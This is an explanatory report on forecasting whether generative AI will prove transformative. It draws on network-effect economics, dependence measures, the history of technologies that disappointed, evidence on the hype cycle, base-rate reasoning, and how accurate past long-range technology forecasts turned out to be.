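Forecast errors come from future shocks and from misjudging the trend, and the second source dominates over long periods. If yearly shocks are about 10 per cent and the forecaster estimates the trend from five past changes, the typical error is about 11 per cent after one year and a factor of 2.7 in either direction after 20 years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for one year's shock affecting the next, the errors they observed matched the model well across technologies and forecasting periods.

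This test is much stronger than any that the measures of breadth have passed, because it uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time. But it concerns only cost. Many of the 53 technologies were industrial chemicals, and a plastic does not become a general-purpose technology because its price falls steadily.

The prices of AI models have fallen faster than transistor prices did. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a given level of performance fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level chosen. This criterion matters because cheaper and better models make new uses possible. But despite lower prices and higher test scores, the time American workers report saving per hour of use has barely changed since 2024.

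## What do network effects and dependence add?

A telephone becomes more useful as more people buy one. This network effect can hold adoption back for years and then speed it up suddenly. A technology can also become important because other systems stop working without it, as a modern factory does without electricity. Early adoption figures don't directly show network effects or dependence, so forecasters have to look for them separately.

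### Direct and indirect effects

Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, started from the fact that a subscriber gains more from such a service as others join. He found that the same price is usually consistent with several different sets of users. At the same price, a telephone network could have no users, because nobody has a reason to buy the first telephone, or many, because most people want a telephone once most others have one.

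Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct network effects from indirect ones. A fax machine has a direct effect because each new owner is one more person to send documents to. Buyers of a personal computer may not care about its other owners, but they benefit indirectly because companies write more software for a type of computer when more people own it. Cars had a milder indirect effect. Foreign makes sold slowly at first, partly because buyers knew that few garages could repair them.

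Compatibility determines how large the network is. A stereo record plays on any make of stereo, so all stereo owners belong to one network. Quadraphonic records, which used four channels of sound, played only on equipment with the same quadraphonic technology, so each technology had its own smaller network. A forecaster who adds up the sales of incompatible products will overestimate the network effect.

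Buyers also have to guess how large a network will become. In Katz and Shapiro's model, if consumers expect a firm to dominate, it can charge more for its product and does become dominant. Strong early sales may therefore reflect buyers' shared expectations as much as the product's quality.

### Critical mass and the fax machine

Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, define critical mass as the smallest network that can exist at any price. In a simplified version of their model, each person would pay $1,000 × their enthusiasm × the share of people who own a machine, and enthusiasm is spread evenly from 0 to 1. When a share n of people own one, the least enthusiastic owner has an enthusiasm of 1 − n. The price at which exactly that many people want a machine is

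price = $1,000 × n × (1 − n)

This is highest, at $250, when half the population owns a machine.

| Price | Possible network sizes |
|---|---|
| $300 | 0 |
| $250 | 0 or 50% |
| $160 | 0, 20% or 80% |
| $90 | 0, 10% or 90% |

At $160, a network of 20 per cent is unstable. If a few owners leave, the machine is no longer worth $160 to some of the others, and they leave too. If a few more people join, the network grows to 80 per cent. Economides and Himmelberg assume that buyers reach the largest possible network at each price, so this network would start at 50 per cent when the price fell to $250. For durable goods such as fax machines, their model gives steep growth instead of a sudden jump.

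The American fax market grew steeply. In 1983 there were fewer than a million machines built to a common standard. Their average price was more than $2,000 in the early 1980s, but it fell to about $500 by 1985 and about $250 by 1987. Sales grew by about 20 per cent a year in the first half of the decade, then more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. Sales therefore more than quadrupled in two years, whereas three more years of 20 per cent growth would have raised them by about 70 per cent.

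Falling prices explain some of this, but Economides and Himmelberg argue that they cannot explain all of it, because the steepest price falls came well before 1987. However, people also put off buying while a price is falling. In Economides and Himmelberg's model, the cost of buying now instead of waiting a year is the interest on the price plus the expected fall in price. At their interest rate of 20 per cent, that cost is $225 for a $500 machine whose price is falling by $125 a year, and $50 for a $250 machine with a steady price. The cost of buying now therefore falls by more than three-quarters when the price halves and then stays steady.

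Economides and Himmelberg allowed for this when they estimated the network effect from annual prices, sales and incomes. In their formula, the price a person would pay rises with the size of the network raised to a power, estimated at 3.6 to 6.2. Doubling the number of fax machines would then multiply the value of each one by 12 to 74, which is hard to believe. They called the estimates "somewhat troubling", and another version of the model gave a power of 2.5, which still means a nearly sixfold increase. They also warned that their margins of error were misleading because they had only 14 or 15 annual observations. Fax machines certainly have a network effect, since one is useless to a lone owner, but these data do not show how large it is.

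### How fast does a network's value grow?

A hundred fax machines can send documents along 9,900 different one-way routes, and the 101st adds 200 more. If every route is equally valuable, a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of users, n². Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of Ethernet, made this argument on a slide around 1980 to persuade customers to build larger office networks. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006), he explains that the slide was about critical mass. If each connection costs C and the network's total value is A × n², then value exceeds cost once n is greater than C/A. The first Ethernet card he sold cost $5,000 in 1980, and the price had fallen to $1,000 by 1982, which would have cut the critical mass by four-fifths if A stayed the same.

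The writer George Gilder named the rule Metcalfe's law in 1993, and internet investors later applied it to networks with millions of users. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), a summary of an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, blames it for "the mad rush for growth and the neglect of profitability" during the dot-com years.

Andrew Odlyzko, who had corrected the claim about internet traffic, and Benjamin Tilly argued that a network's value grows more slowly, like n log n. Hettinga (2005) forwarded their abstract to a cryptography mailing list in a message titled *FYI*. *Exploring Network Economics* (2011) describes one way to derive this growth rate from Zipf's law. Suppose your second most valuable contact is worth half as much to you as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. In a network of n people, the network's total value to you is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which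 grows like log n. Multiplying by n users gives n log n.

| Rule | Value per user, from 1 million to 10 million users | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| n (broadcasting) | unchanged | 10 times |
| n log n | 1.17 times | about 12 times |
| n² | 10 times | 100 times |

If a network's value grows as n log n, a network of one million people is almost as useful to each member as one of ten million. Network effects would then matter a great deal in a technology's first years and little afterwards.

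Odlyzko and Tilly thought their n log n rule also helped explain why large networks often resist connecting to small ones. Under the n² rule, a network of nine million users and one of a million would gain equally from connecting, so both should want to. Under n log n, the smaller network's users would gain more than twice as much in total as the larger network's users. The argument is not decisive, because Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, since compatibility gives away their advantage over rivals.

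Metcalfe conceded that nobody had tested his law numerically and suggested that A might fall as a network grows, since people can receive too much email. *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) found that the value of simulated random networks lay between the two rules.

Company data seem to support value growing faster with the number of users, n. *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses annual revenue as the measure of value. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's monthly users grew 2.3-fold, from 1.23 to 2.80 billion, and its revenue grew 11-fold. From 2004 to 2020, the typical error was 14 per cent of the range for n log n, 6 per cent for n² and 3 per cent for n³.

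But revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to the number of users, such as showing more advertisements or charging more for them. At the Chinese company Tencent, users fell slightly from 2018 to 2019 while revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion, which no rule based on size can explain. *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality* (Van Hove, 2016) points out that a better service can also raise a network's value. Both companies improved their services as they grew, so fitting a curve to users and revenue attributes all the gains from those improvements to size.

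### Why an S-curve is not enough

Adoption data cannot settle the matter either. A high imitation coefficient (q) in the Bass model can look like a network effect, but steadily falling prices can produce the same curve. Suppose people buy a product once its price falls below a fixed share of their income, incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the price falls by a third every year. With a typical spread of incomes, penetration could follow an S-curve of 2, 7, 16, 31, 50, 69, 84, 93 and 98 per cent in successive years without any buyer influencing another.

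Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004), in *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*, tested the two explanations by pooling published estimates of the Bass model. The ratio of the imitation coefficient (q) to the innovation coefficient (p) was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as expected if differences between buyers produce the curve. It was also higher for products with competing standards, where buyers have reason to watch what others choose. Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate, and they cannot be separated using a single adoption curve. A better test would be whether the same person gains more when others join, for example when two incompatible networks connect.

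### Which of the three technologies has one?

The transistor had at most a weak network effect. The owner of a transistor radio gained nothing directly when a neighbour bought one. Larger sales made transistors cheaper, but this was an economy of scale in production, which many products share.

The internet had both kinds of network effect. Email is worth more when more people have it, and a larger audience gave companies a reason to build websites. The internet's early adoption figures were a poor guide to its importance partly because it was less useful when people declined to join in 1995 than it was when they joined in 1999.

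A chatbot would draft a letter equally well if nobody else used it. In Economides and Himmelberg's terms, almost all of its value is there for the first user, so it doesn't need a critical mass of users. This helps explain generative AI's fast start, but it also gives us less reason to expect its later growth to be self-reinforcing. People who think generative AI has a network effect usually give one of three reasons.

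The first is data feedback, in which companies use people's conversations and ratings to improve their models. This could be an indirect network effect, but it depends on what a company does with the data, and the benefit probably shrinks as data accumulate. In simple statistical problems, halving an error takes four times as many observations. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* that, with few exceptions, only firms with several products can exploit these loops. Companies with far fewer users than OpenAI have built models that rival its best, which suggests that conversation data are not decisive.

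The case for network effects is stronger with developers, because more users attract more companies that build software around AI models, as happened with personal computers. Much of this software can work with models from several suppliers because it sends them ordinary text requests, so the relevant network is closer to all AI users than to one company's customers. Such a network gives a supplier little protection from competitors, but it could still make the technology as a whole more useful over time.

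Shared tools are the newest of the three. Colleagues exchange prompts and custom assistants, and software agents that act for different people may one day deal with one another. An agent can book a meeting with another agent only if other people have agents too. So far, such uses are a small part of what people report doing with generative AI. Learning about a chatbot from a colleague is different because it speeds adoption without making the chatbot more valuable.

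The effect can also be negative. A job applicant who uses AI to polish a cover letter may stand out, but if every applicant does so, none gains an advantage and employers have more letters to read.

### Relying on existing systems

A new technology can depend on existing infrastructure, and other systems can come to depend on the technology. The first kind of dependence can help a technology spread quickly, because somebody has already paid for the infrastructure. Most American homes in the 1990s had a telephone line, so a household with a computer needed only a modem and a subscription to go online. The telephone had needed a new wire to every building. Generative AI also benefited from existing infrastructure, because people already had the internet, phones and computers.

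Reliance on an earlier technology also gives an early indication of how widely a new one can spread, since a service that needs the internet cannot reach people who lack it. Vannuccini and Prytkova call this layering a "superposition of systems" and regard it as typical of infrastructure.

### When other systems rely on the technology

The opposite kind of dependence, in which other systems come to rely on the new technology, is better evidence of lasting importance. There are three ways to measure it.

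Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, show how far a technology reaches through supply chains. Suppose AI services make up 2 per cent of a bank's costs and software makes up 10 per cent, and AI makes up 20 per cent of its software suppliers' costs. The bank's total reliance on AI is 2 + (10 × 0.2), or 4 per cent of its costs, twice the direct share.

Vannuccini and Prytkova report Prytkova's analysis of links between industries and information technologies. Between 1977–1990 and 2005–2020, AI gained links to more industries than any other technology in the comparison, but its links were the weakest on average. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of job advertisements in the American information industry and 0.1 per cent in construction. These data predate ChatGPT, and adoption has since grown enormously. But intensity of use remains low, so the distinction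 between many links and strong ones still applies.

The second measure is the loss an outage would cause, which depends on what people can do instead and for how long. American workers reported in 2026 that generative AI saved them 2.2 per cent of all working hours. If they could go back to their old methods, they would lose about that much time without it. Dependence begins when the loss is larger than the original gain, because firms have dismissed the people who knew the old methods or scrapped the equipment. In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova judged that AI had close substitutes and that most industries would keep working without it. This was also true of chatbots for most users in the following years, but it may change as firms hand whole processes to AI agents.

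A firm may be able to change AI suppliers in a week and still be unable to do without AI. How easily firms can switch matters to investors in a particular company, but anyone forecasting the technology's importance needs to know how hard it would be to do without AI altogether.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists often use a simpler measure, the technology's share of spending. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an economy with efficient markets, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises total output by

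growth in output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the industry's productivity

If an industry's sales equal 2 per cent of GDP and it becomes 10 per cent more productive, the economy's output rises by 0.2 per cent. The industry's position in the supply chain makes no further difference, because its sales already include what other industries buy from it. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity applies this result, known as Hulten's theorem.

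The theorem would make it easy to forecast importance from early sales, but it holds only for small changes. Suppose electricity accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs, and its supply falls to a fraction x of the normal level. A standard formula gives output, relative to normal, as

(0.02 × xʳ + 0.98)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ measures how easily firms can replace electricity with other inputs. At σ = 0 they cannot replace it at all, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes x^0.02.

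| Ease of replacement (σ) | Output lost if supply falls 10% | Output lost if supply falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 24% |

For the small cut, the loss is close to the theorem's 0.2 per cent at all three values of σ, though it would be much larger if electricity were almost impossible to replace. For a large cut, the theorem gives 1 per cent, but the true loss could be 24 times greater. Early sales figures reveal the spending share but almost nothing about σ, which determines dependence. People usually learn its value only after a shortage.

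The theorem also assumes that prices reflect what products are worth to their buyers. Many people use generative AI for free, so its sales understate its value to them. Market power and untaxed harms, such as pollution, further weaken the link between price and value.

### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova propose that dependence is a better way to understand AI than the idea of a general-purpose technology. They call AI a "large technical system", a term historians of technology use for networks of equipment and organisations such as railways, telephone systems and electricity grids. On their account, a general-purpose technology is a single component that many industries adopt, whereas AI combines algorithms, computing hardware and data, each with its own industry.

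With this approach, a forecaster looks at different evidence, such as reverse salients, load factor and momentum. A reverse salient is a part of the system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. Load factor is the ratio of average to maximum output, which indicates how fully people are using the system. Momentum is the stage at which a system has become so large and embedded that it is hard to change. This is close to what forecasters mean by lasting importance, but by definition it appears late.

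Vannuccini and Prytkova's approach would count a technology as large if a single industry used it heavily or if many industries used it a little. Almost every successful technology would pass that test, so it cannot separate the important ones from the rest. The approach is more useful for showing where a system might get stuck.

### Electricity and data centres

By 2026 AI's reverse salient was physical. The International Energy Agency found that data centres, which serve email, video and banking as well as AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The agency projects that this will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment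 By 2030* (November 2026) reports this projection and identifies slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on growth.

These figures measure how much AI relies on the electricity grid rather than how much the economy relies on AI. A data centre uses the same power whether or not its customers could manage without it, and some of that power goes to training future models, which is a form of investment.

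The $4 trillion reflects the expectations of investors and technology companies, which can be wrong, as they were about fibre in the late 1990s. Even a completed data centre is evidence only that someone expected customers. The agency also says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support and that not all will be built.

Investment can create a different kind of dependence before customers arrive. Lenders, equipment makers and power companies that have committed money to data centres need AI to succeed, even if few firms rely on it. To measure reliance on AI itself, a forecaster would need to know how much of the data centres' capacity customers use, what they pay, and what they do when the service goes down.

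## How often do promising technologies disappoint?

People usually compare generative AI with the transistor, the internet, electricity or the personal computer, which are famous because they succeeded. These cases can show how often important technologies gave an early sign of their importance, but not how often the same sign appeared in technologies that had little impact. A forecaster who looks only at successes will conclude that AI will succeed too, almost regardless of its early data.

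The missing cases are false positives, technologies that had strong sales, large orders or expert backing early on but then mattered much less than forecast. Some found buyers quickly and then lost them, while others attracted heavy investment but never enough users to justify it.

### Fast uptake that faded

Citizens' band (CB) radio lets people talk over short distances. Americans had been able to use it since 1958, but it became popular during the oil crisis of 1973–74, when lorry drivers used it to find fuel and warn each other of speed checks. By 1976 the Federal Communications Commission was receiving hundreds of thousands of licence applications a month. Carmakers offered factory-fitted sets, and manufacturers expanded as if demand would keep growing. Sales collapsed soon afterwards, and Hy-Gain, a leading manufacturer, went bankrupt.

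CB radio's network effect turned negative. There were only 23 channels (40 from 1977), so each new user in a busy area made it harder for the others to hold a conversation. The change to 40 channels also left shops with old sets that few people wanted. Lorry drivers, who had a practical reason to use CB, kept using it.

Television makers launched 3D sets in 2010, after the 3D film *Avatar* broke box-office records, and promoted them as the next step after high definition. According to the market research firm NPD, 3D sets made up 23 per cent of American television sales in 2012 but only 8 per cent in 2016, and the last large manufacturers dropped them the following year. Viewers had to wear special glasses, and there was little to watch in 3D. Many buyers had wanted a good large screen, which often came with 3D, so sales were a poor measure of how many people watched in 3D. Asking owners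 how often they used the feature would have given an earlier warning.

Generative AI does better on that test, since most of its users return to it every week, though many of them pay nothing.

### Heavy investment and too few users

In the 1960s the governments of Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States funded the development of supersonic airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration forecast a market for 500 by 1990, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of the aircraft Boeing was designing. Congress stopped funding Boeing's project in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Many governments banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, fuel became expensive, and wide-bodied jets such as the Boeing 747 carried far more passengers at a lower cost per seat. A reservation committed an airline to much less than a purchase, so the reservations were weak evidence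 of demand.

American electricity companies ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 by 2000. In 2000 it had about 100, which supplied a fifth of its electricity. Reactors cost more and took longer to build than planned, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis. Companies later cancelled every order they had placed between 1974 and 1978. But France came to generate about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, so the American disappointment was due to policy and finance as well as the technology.

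A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single organisation controls it. After Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, showed that the idea worked, companies expected blockchains to change much of business. According to AuManufacturing, firms that added "blockchain" to their names in 2017 saw their share prices soar whether or not they used the technology. The Australian stock exchange spent years rebuilding its settlement system around a blockchain, then abandoned the project in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. People still trade cryptocurrencies worldwide, but few other uses have spread. A shared ledger helps people who do not trust one another and have no middleman they all trust. Most companies already had a bank, an exchange or an ordinary database that did the job more cheaply.

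Generative AI already has the users that these projects lacked, although investors could still build more data centres than those users will pay for.

### Testing the hype cycle

The best-known account of technological disappointment is the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced in 1995. In it, expectations of a technology climb over time to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream users adopt the technology. Taken literally, the cycle implies that no technology fails permanently. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that promoters of failed technologies use it to argue that success is inevitable.

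Gartner's annual chart often places technologies that later succeed at a similar stage to ones that later fail. CIO (2010) reported that 3D televisions and the 4G mobile standard were nearing the peak in the 2010 edition, with tablets and internet television close behind. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that in August 2016 machine learning had reached the peak and blockchain was approaching it. Being near the peak therefore gave investors little indication of which technologies would matter.

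Whether technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle at all is doubtful. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, said that most do. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had so far had little success confirming this by experiment. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. They compared three of these technologies, including solar panels and tidal power, with counts of news articles and online searches, and strongly criticised Gartner's method. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies.

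Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed two decades of Gartner's Hype Cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he counted only a handful that had passed through the stages in roughly the expected order. Many appeared on only one chart.

The most favourable result comes from *Picking the ICT technology winners*, in which Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen analysed 151 technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites their work as evidence that most technologies pass through all five stages. But Gartner's analysts decide where each technology goes on the chart, so the result may mean only that the analysts moved technologies along the curve as their model predicted.

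Researchers also disagree about where generative AI belongs on the hype cycle. A Gartner analyst quoted by FutureCIO (2024) said it was past the peak, and Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places it in the trough. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* also finds signs of the cycle in Twitter posts. But Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes an exploratory 2026 study by Juan Pablo Mora-López and colleagues, *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, that found no trough in venture capital, start-ups, web traffic, searches or media coverage, apart from a dip in traffic in mid-2023. The study suggests that a free product aimed at individuals may skip some stages.

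Both sides could be right, because business managers can become disillusioned with a product while the public uses it more. Linden and Fenn wrote that hype peaks when there is almost no adoption, but generative AI was already widely used by 2024. Continued investment is weak evidence that no trough is coming, since telecommunications investment was still rising shortly before it crashed.

### Sales slumps after take-off

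Sales records are better evidence than expectations because nobody has to judge where a product sits on a curve. In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) looked for products whose sales peaked, fell substantially for at least two years, then rose above the old peak, a pattern they call a saddle. Between a third and a half of the consumer electronics products they studied in the United States showed this pattern, depending on how deep a fall had to be to count.

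They explain the slump by dividing buyers into an early market of enthusiasts and a main market of everyone else. If the two groups rarely talk to each other, sales to enthusiasts can run out before the main market starts buying. In their simulations, more than half of products had a saddle when the groups communicated little, compared with fewer than 5 per cent when people communicated almost as much across the groups as within them.

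In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis tracked ten household products in up to 19 countries and recorded 156 cases in which a product's sales took off in a country. In 148 cases, sales later fell by at least 10 per cent for two years or more, and in 120 they eventually passed the old peak. Under a stricter definition of a saddle, close to that of Goldenberg and colleagues, 46 per cent of the 156 cases had one. On average, slumps began nine years after take-off, and those that ended lasted eight years.

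The causes of slumps varied by product. For electronics, slumps tended to begin at similar levels of penetration across countries, as the two-market explanation predicts. They were also more common when patenting surged, perhaps because buyers were waiting for a better version. For kitchen and laundry appliances, recessions and patenting mattered, but the gap between the two markets did not.

A sales slump is therefore poor evidence that a product has failed, since four in five slumps were temporary. But this recovery rate applies only to products that had already taken off, because Chandrasekaran and Tellis excluded products that never reached a mass market. Some slumps were final. By the end of the data in 2008, DVD players had recovered in only one of the ten countries where their sales had slumped, and streaming later replaced them.

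People can keep using a product while its sales slump. Average penetration rose from 31 per cent at the start of a slump to 41 per cent when sales recovered, because households kept the machines they had. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a sales slump would be a fall in the number of new users, which could happen while the total was still growing.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of promising technologies prove transformative, and that an early signal, such as rapid adoption, appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has a complete list of promising technologies from which to measure them. The table applies them to 1,000 technologies, then repeats the calculation assuming that 20 per cent prove transformative.

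| | Base rate of 5% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative technologies | 50 | 200 |
| ... of which have the signal | 40 | 160 |
| Other technologies | 950 | 800 |
| ... of which have the signal | 190 | 160 |
| Chance that a technology with the signal is transformative | 40 of 230, or 17% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

At the lower base rate, the signal more than triples the chance that a technology is transformative, but 83 per cent of the technologies that have it are not. Ten transformative technologies also lack the signal. The transistor would have been one of them if the signal were rapid early sales.

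Studying more successes would barely improve the forecast. Even if the signal appeared in every transformative technology, the chance that a technology with the signal is transformative would rise only from 17 to 21 per cent (50 of 240). If the signal instead appeared in 5 per cent of the other technologies, not 20 per cent, that chance would rise to 46 per cent. The most useful evidence is therefore how often disappointing technologies had the signal, which comparisons with the transistor and the internet cannot show.

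Forecasters often combine several signals, which is easier using odds, the ratio of transformative technologies to others. A base rate of 5 per cent is odds of 1:19. A signal that is four times as common among transformative technologies as among others multiplies the odds by four, giving 4:19, or 17 per cent. A second, equally strong signal that is independent of the first would multiply them by four again, giving 16:19, or 46 per cent.

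Early signals are rarely independent. Suppose that, among technologies with the first signal, the second appears in 90 per cent of those that prove transformative and 75 per cent of the rest. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance from 17 to 20 per cent, rather than to the 46 per cent expected if the signals were independent. For generative AI, media coverage, job advertisements, executives' comments and venture capital all increased after ChatGPT's release. Each may partly reflect the same excitement, so treating them as four independent signals would greatly overstate the evidence. Evidence from a different source, such as higher output at firms that use AI, would add more.

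### Choosing a comparison class for AI

In the table, raising the base rate from 5 to 20 per cent changes the forecast slightly more than finding the signal does. Analysts who agree about AI's adoption can therefore reach very different conclusions if they compare AI with different groups of technologies.

Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology compare it with electricity and the computer. Economists put technologies in that class partly because of their large effects, which guarantees the class a success rate close to 100 per cent. Those who see a speculative boom compare AI with blockchain, as AuManufacturing does. Both groups may be assuming part of the answer.

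Earlier waves of AI are another possible reference class, and some clearly disappointed. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) examines whether one of them has been forgotten. Around 2000, researchers hoped to label web pages so that software agents could understand them and make appointments for people. AI companies now promise something similar, but those earlier agents never reached the general public. Earlier AI systems never had hundreds of millions of users, so their record may be a poor guide to generative AI.

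A forecaster could compare generative AI only with technologies that most adults adopted within a few years, such as smartphones. But rapid adoption would then define the class, so treating it as further evidence of importance would count it twice. The class is also small, and its members' economic effects are disputed. Few of these technologies faded quickly, so they are better evidence that people will keep using generative AI than that it will transform the economy.

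## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

The main studies of old long-range technology forecasts put their accuracy between 14 and 76 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted as correct. Nearly all of the studies scored predictions of whether something would exist by a certain date, and very few scored predictions of how much it would matter.

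### Predictions scored by panels of experts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or better, and about 45 per cent passed. Predictions about computers and communication were about 80 per cent accurate, compared with less than about 50 per cent in all other fields.

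The forecasts that the judges rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining lowest.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that one could find "a responsible opinion" that each innovation was very likely, and that they would agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to happen. The wording is ambiguous, but the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. Kahn and Wiener gave those innovations odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or chances of 17 to 83 per cent, so each item on the main list should have had a chance above 83 per cent, roughly double the share that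 came true.

A later panel rated forecasts much more favorably. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Accuracy differed sharply between information technologies, such as sensors and communications, and technologies that work by physical effects, such as weapons.

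A forecast received the full score if the system it described had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often field new technology only when a war requires it. Under the rule, one working unmanned scout vehicle counts as much as ten thousand. Some forecasters may also have known what armies already planned to build. Major American weapons programmes commonly take about two decades from concept to first use, so a forecast for 2020 made in the late 1990s could partly describe existing plans.

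### Forecasts scored by date

In 2011 the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, examined 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, and did a further study in 2012. It counted a forecast as successful if the predicted event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti's summary of the published results gives success rates of 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones.

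Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, then paid for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead on technology, the economy, population and energy. It drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of the 435 forecasts the researchers could check, 152 (35 per cent) were successful. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology and 19 per cent for the economy. It also varied by forecasting method, as shown in the table, which leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

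| Method | Successful forecasts | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | 3 |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 37 (41%) | 1 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 (30%) | 4 |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 (16%) | 1 |

In the table, forecasts based on trends were more accurate than expert forecasts, by a margin too large to be chance. But the table may understate the accuracy of expert forecasting, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND Corporation study that was often vaguely worded. For instance, RAND's experts predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

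Mullins also estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method did better. The statistical test does not support this conclusion, because passing it showed only that a method was not clearly worse than guessing. "Asking experts" passed despite scoring below 21 per cent.

Unlike the earlier work, the study found that accuracy did not fall for longer forecasts. Success rates were 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for more than 20. But the 30 per cent rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin. A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens in any of seven calendar years, and a thirty-year forecast if it happens in any of 19. Mullins's random-guess baseline spreads events evenly over 59 years, so guesses would be right about 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty.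 The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as chance, while the longest did little better than chance.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, reviewed the field for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. One reason was that some forecasts were vaguely worded. For example, RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as such a store, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check.

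Few forecasters stated probabilities, so their records are hard to judge. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but badly if they were 90 per cent sure. Most forecasts also have no baseline, such as a poll taken at the time or a simple extension of the existing trend, to show how hard they were, so a forecaster can score highly by predicting only what everyone expects. Mullins's study used a random guesser as a baseline, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by it because it is not clear what a random forecast of an invention would be. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their predictions.

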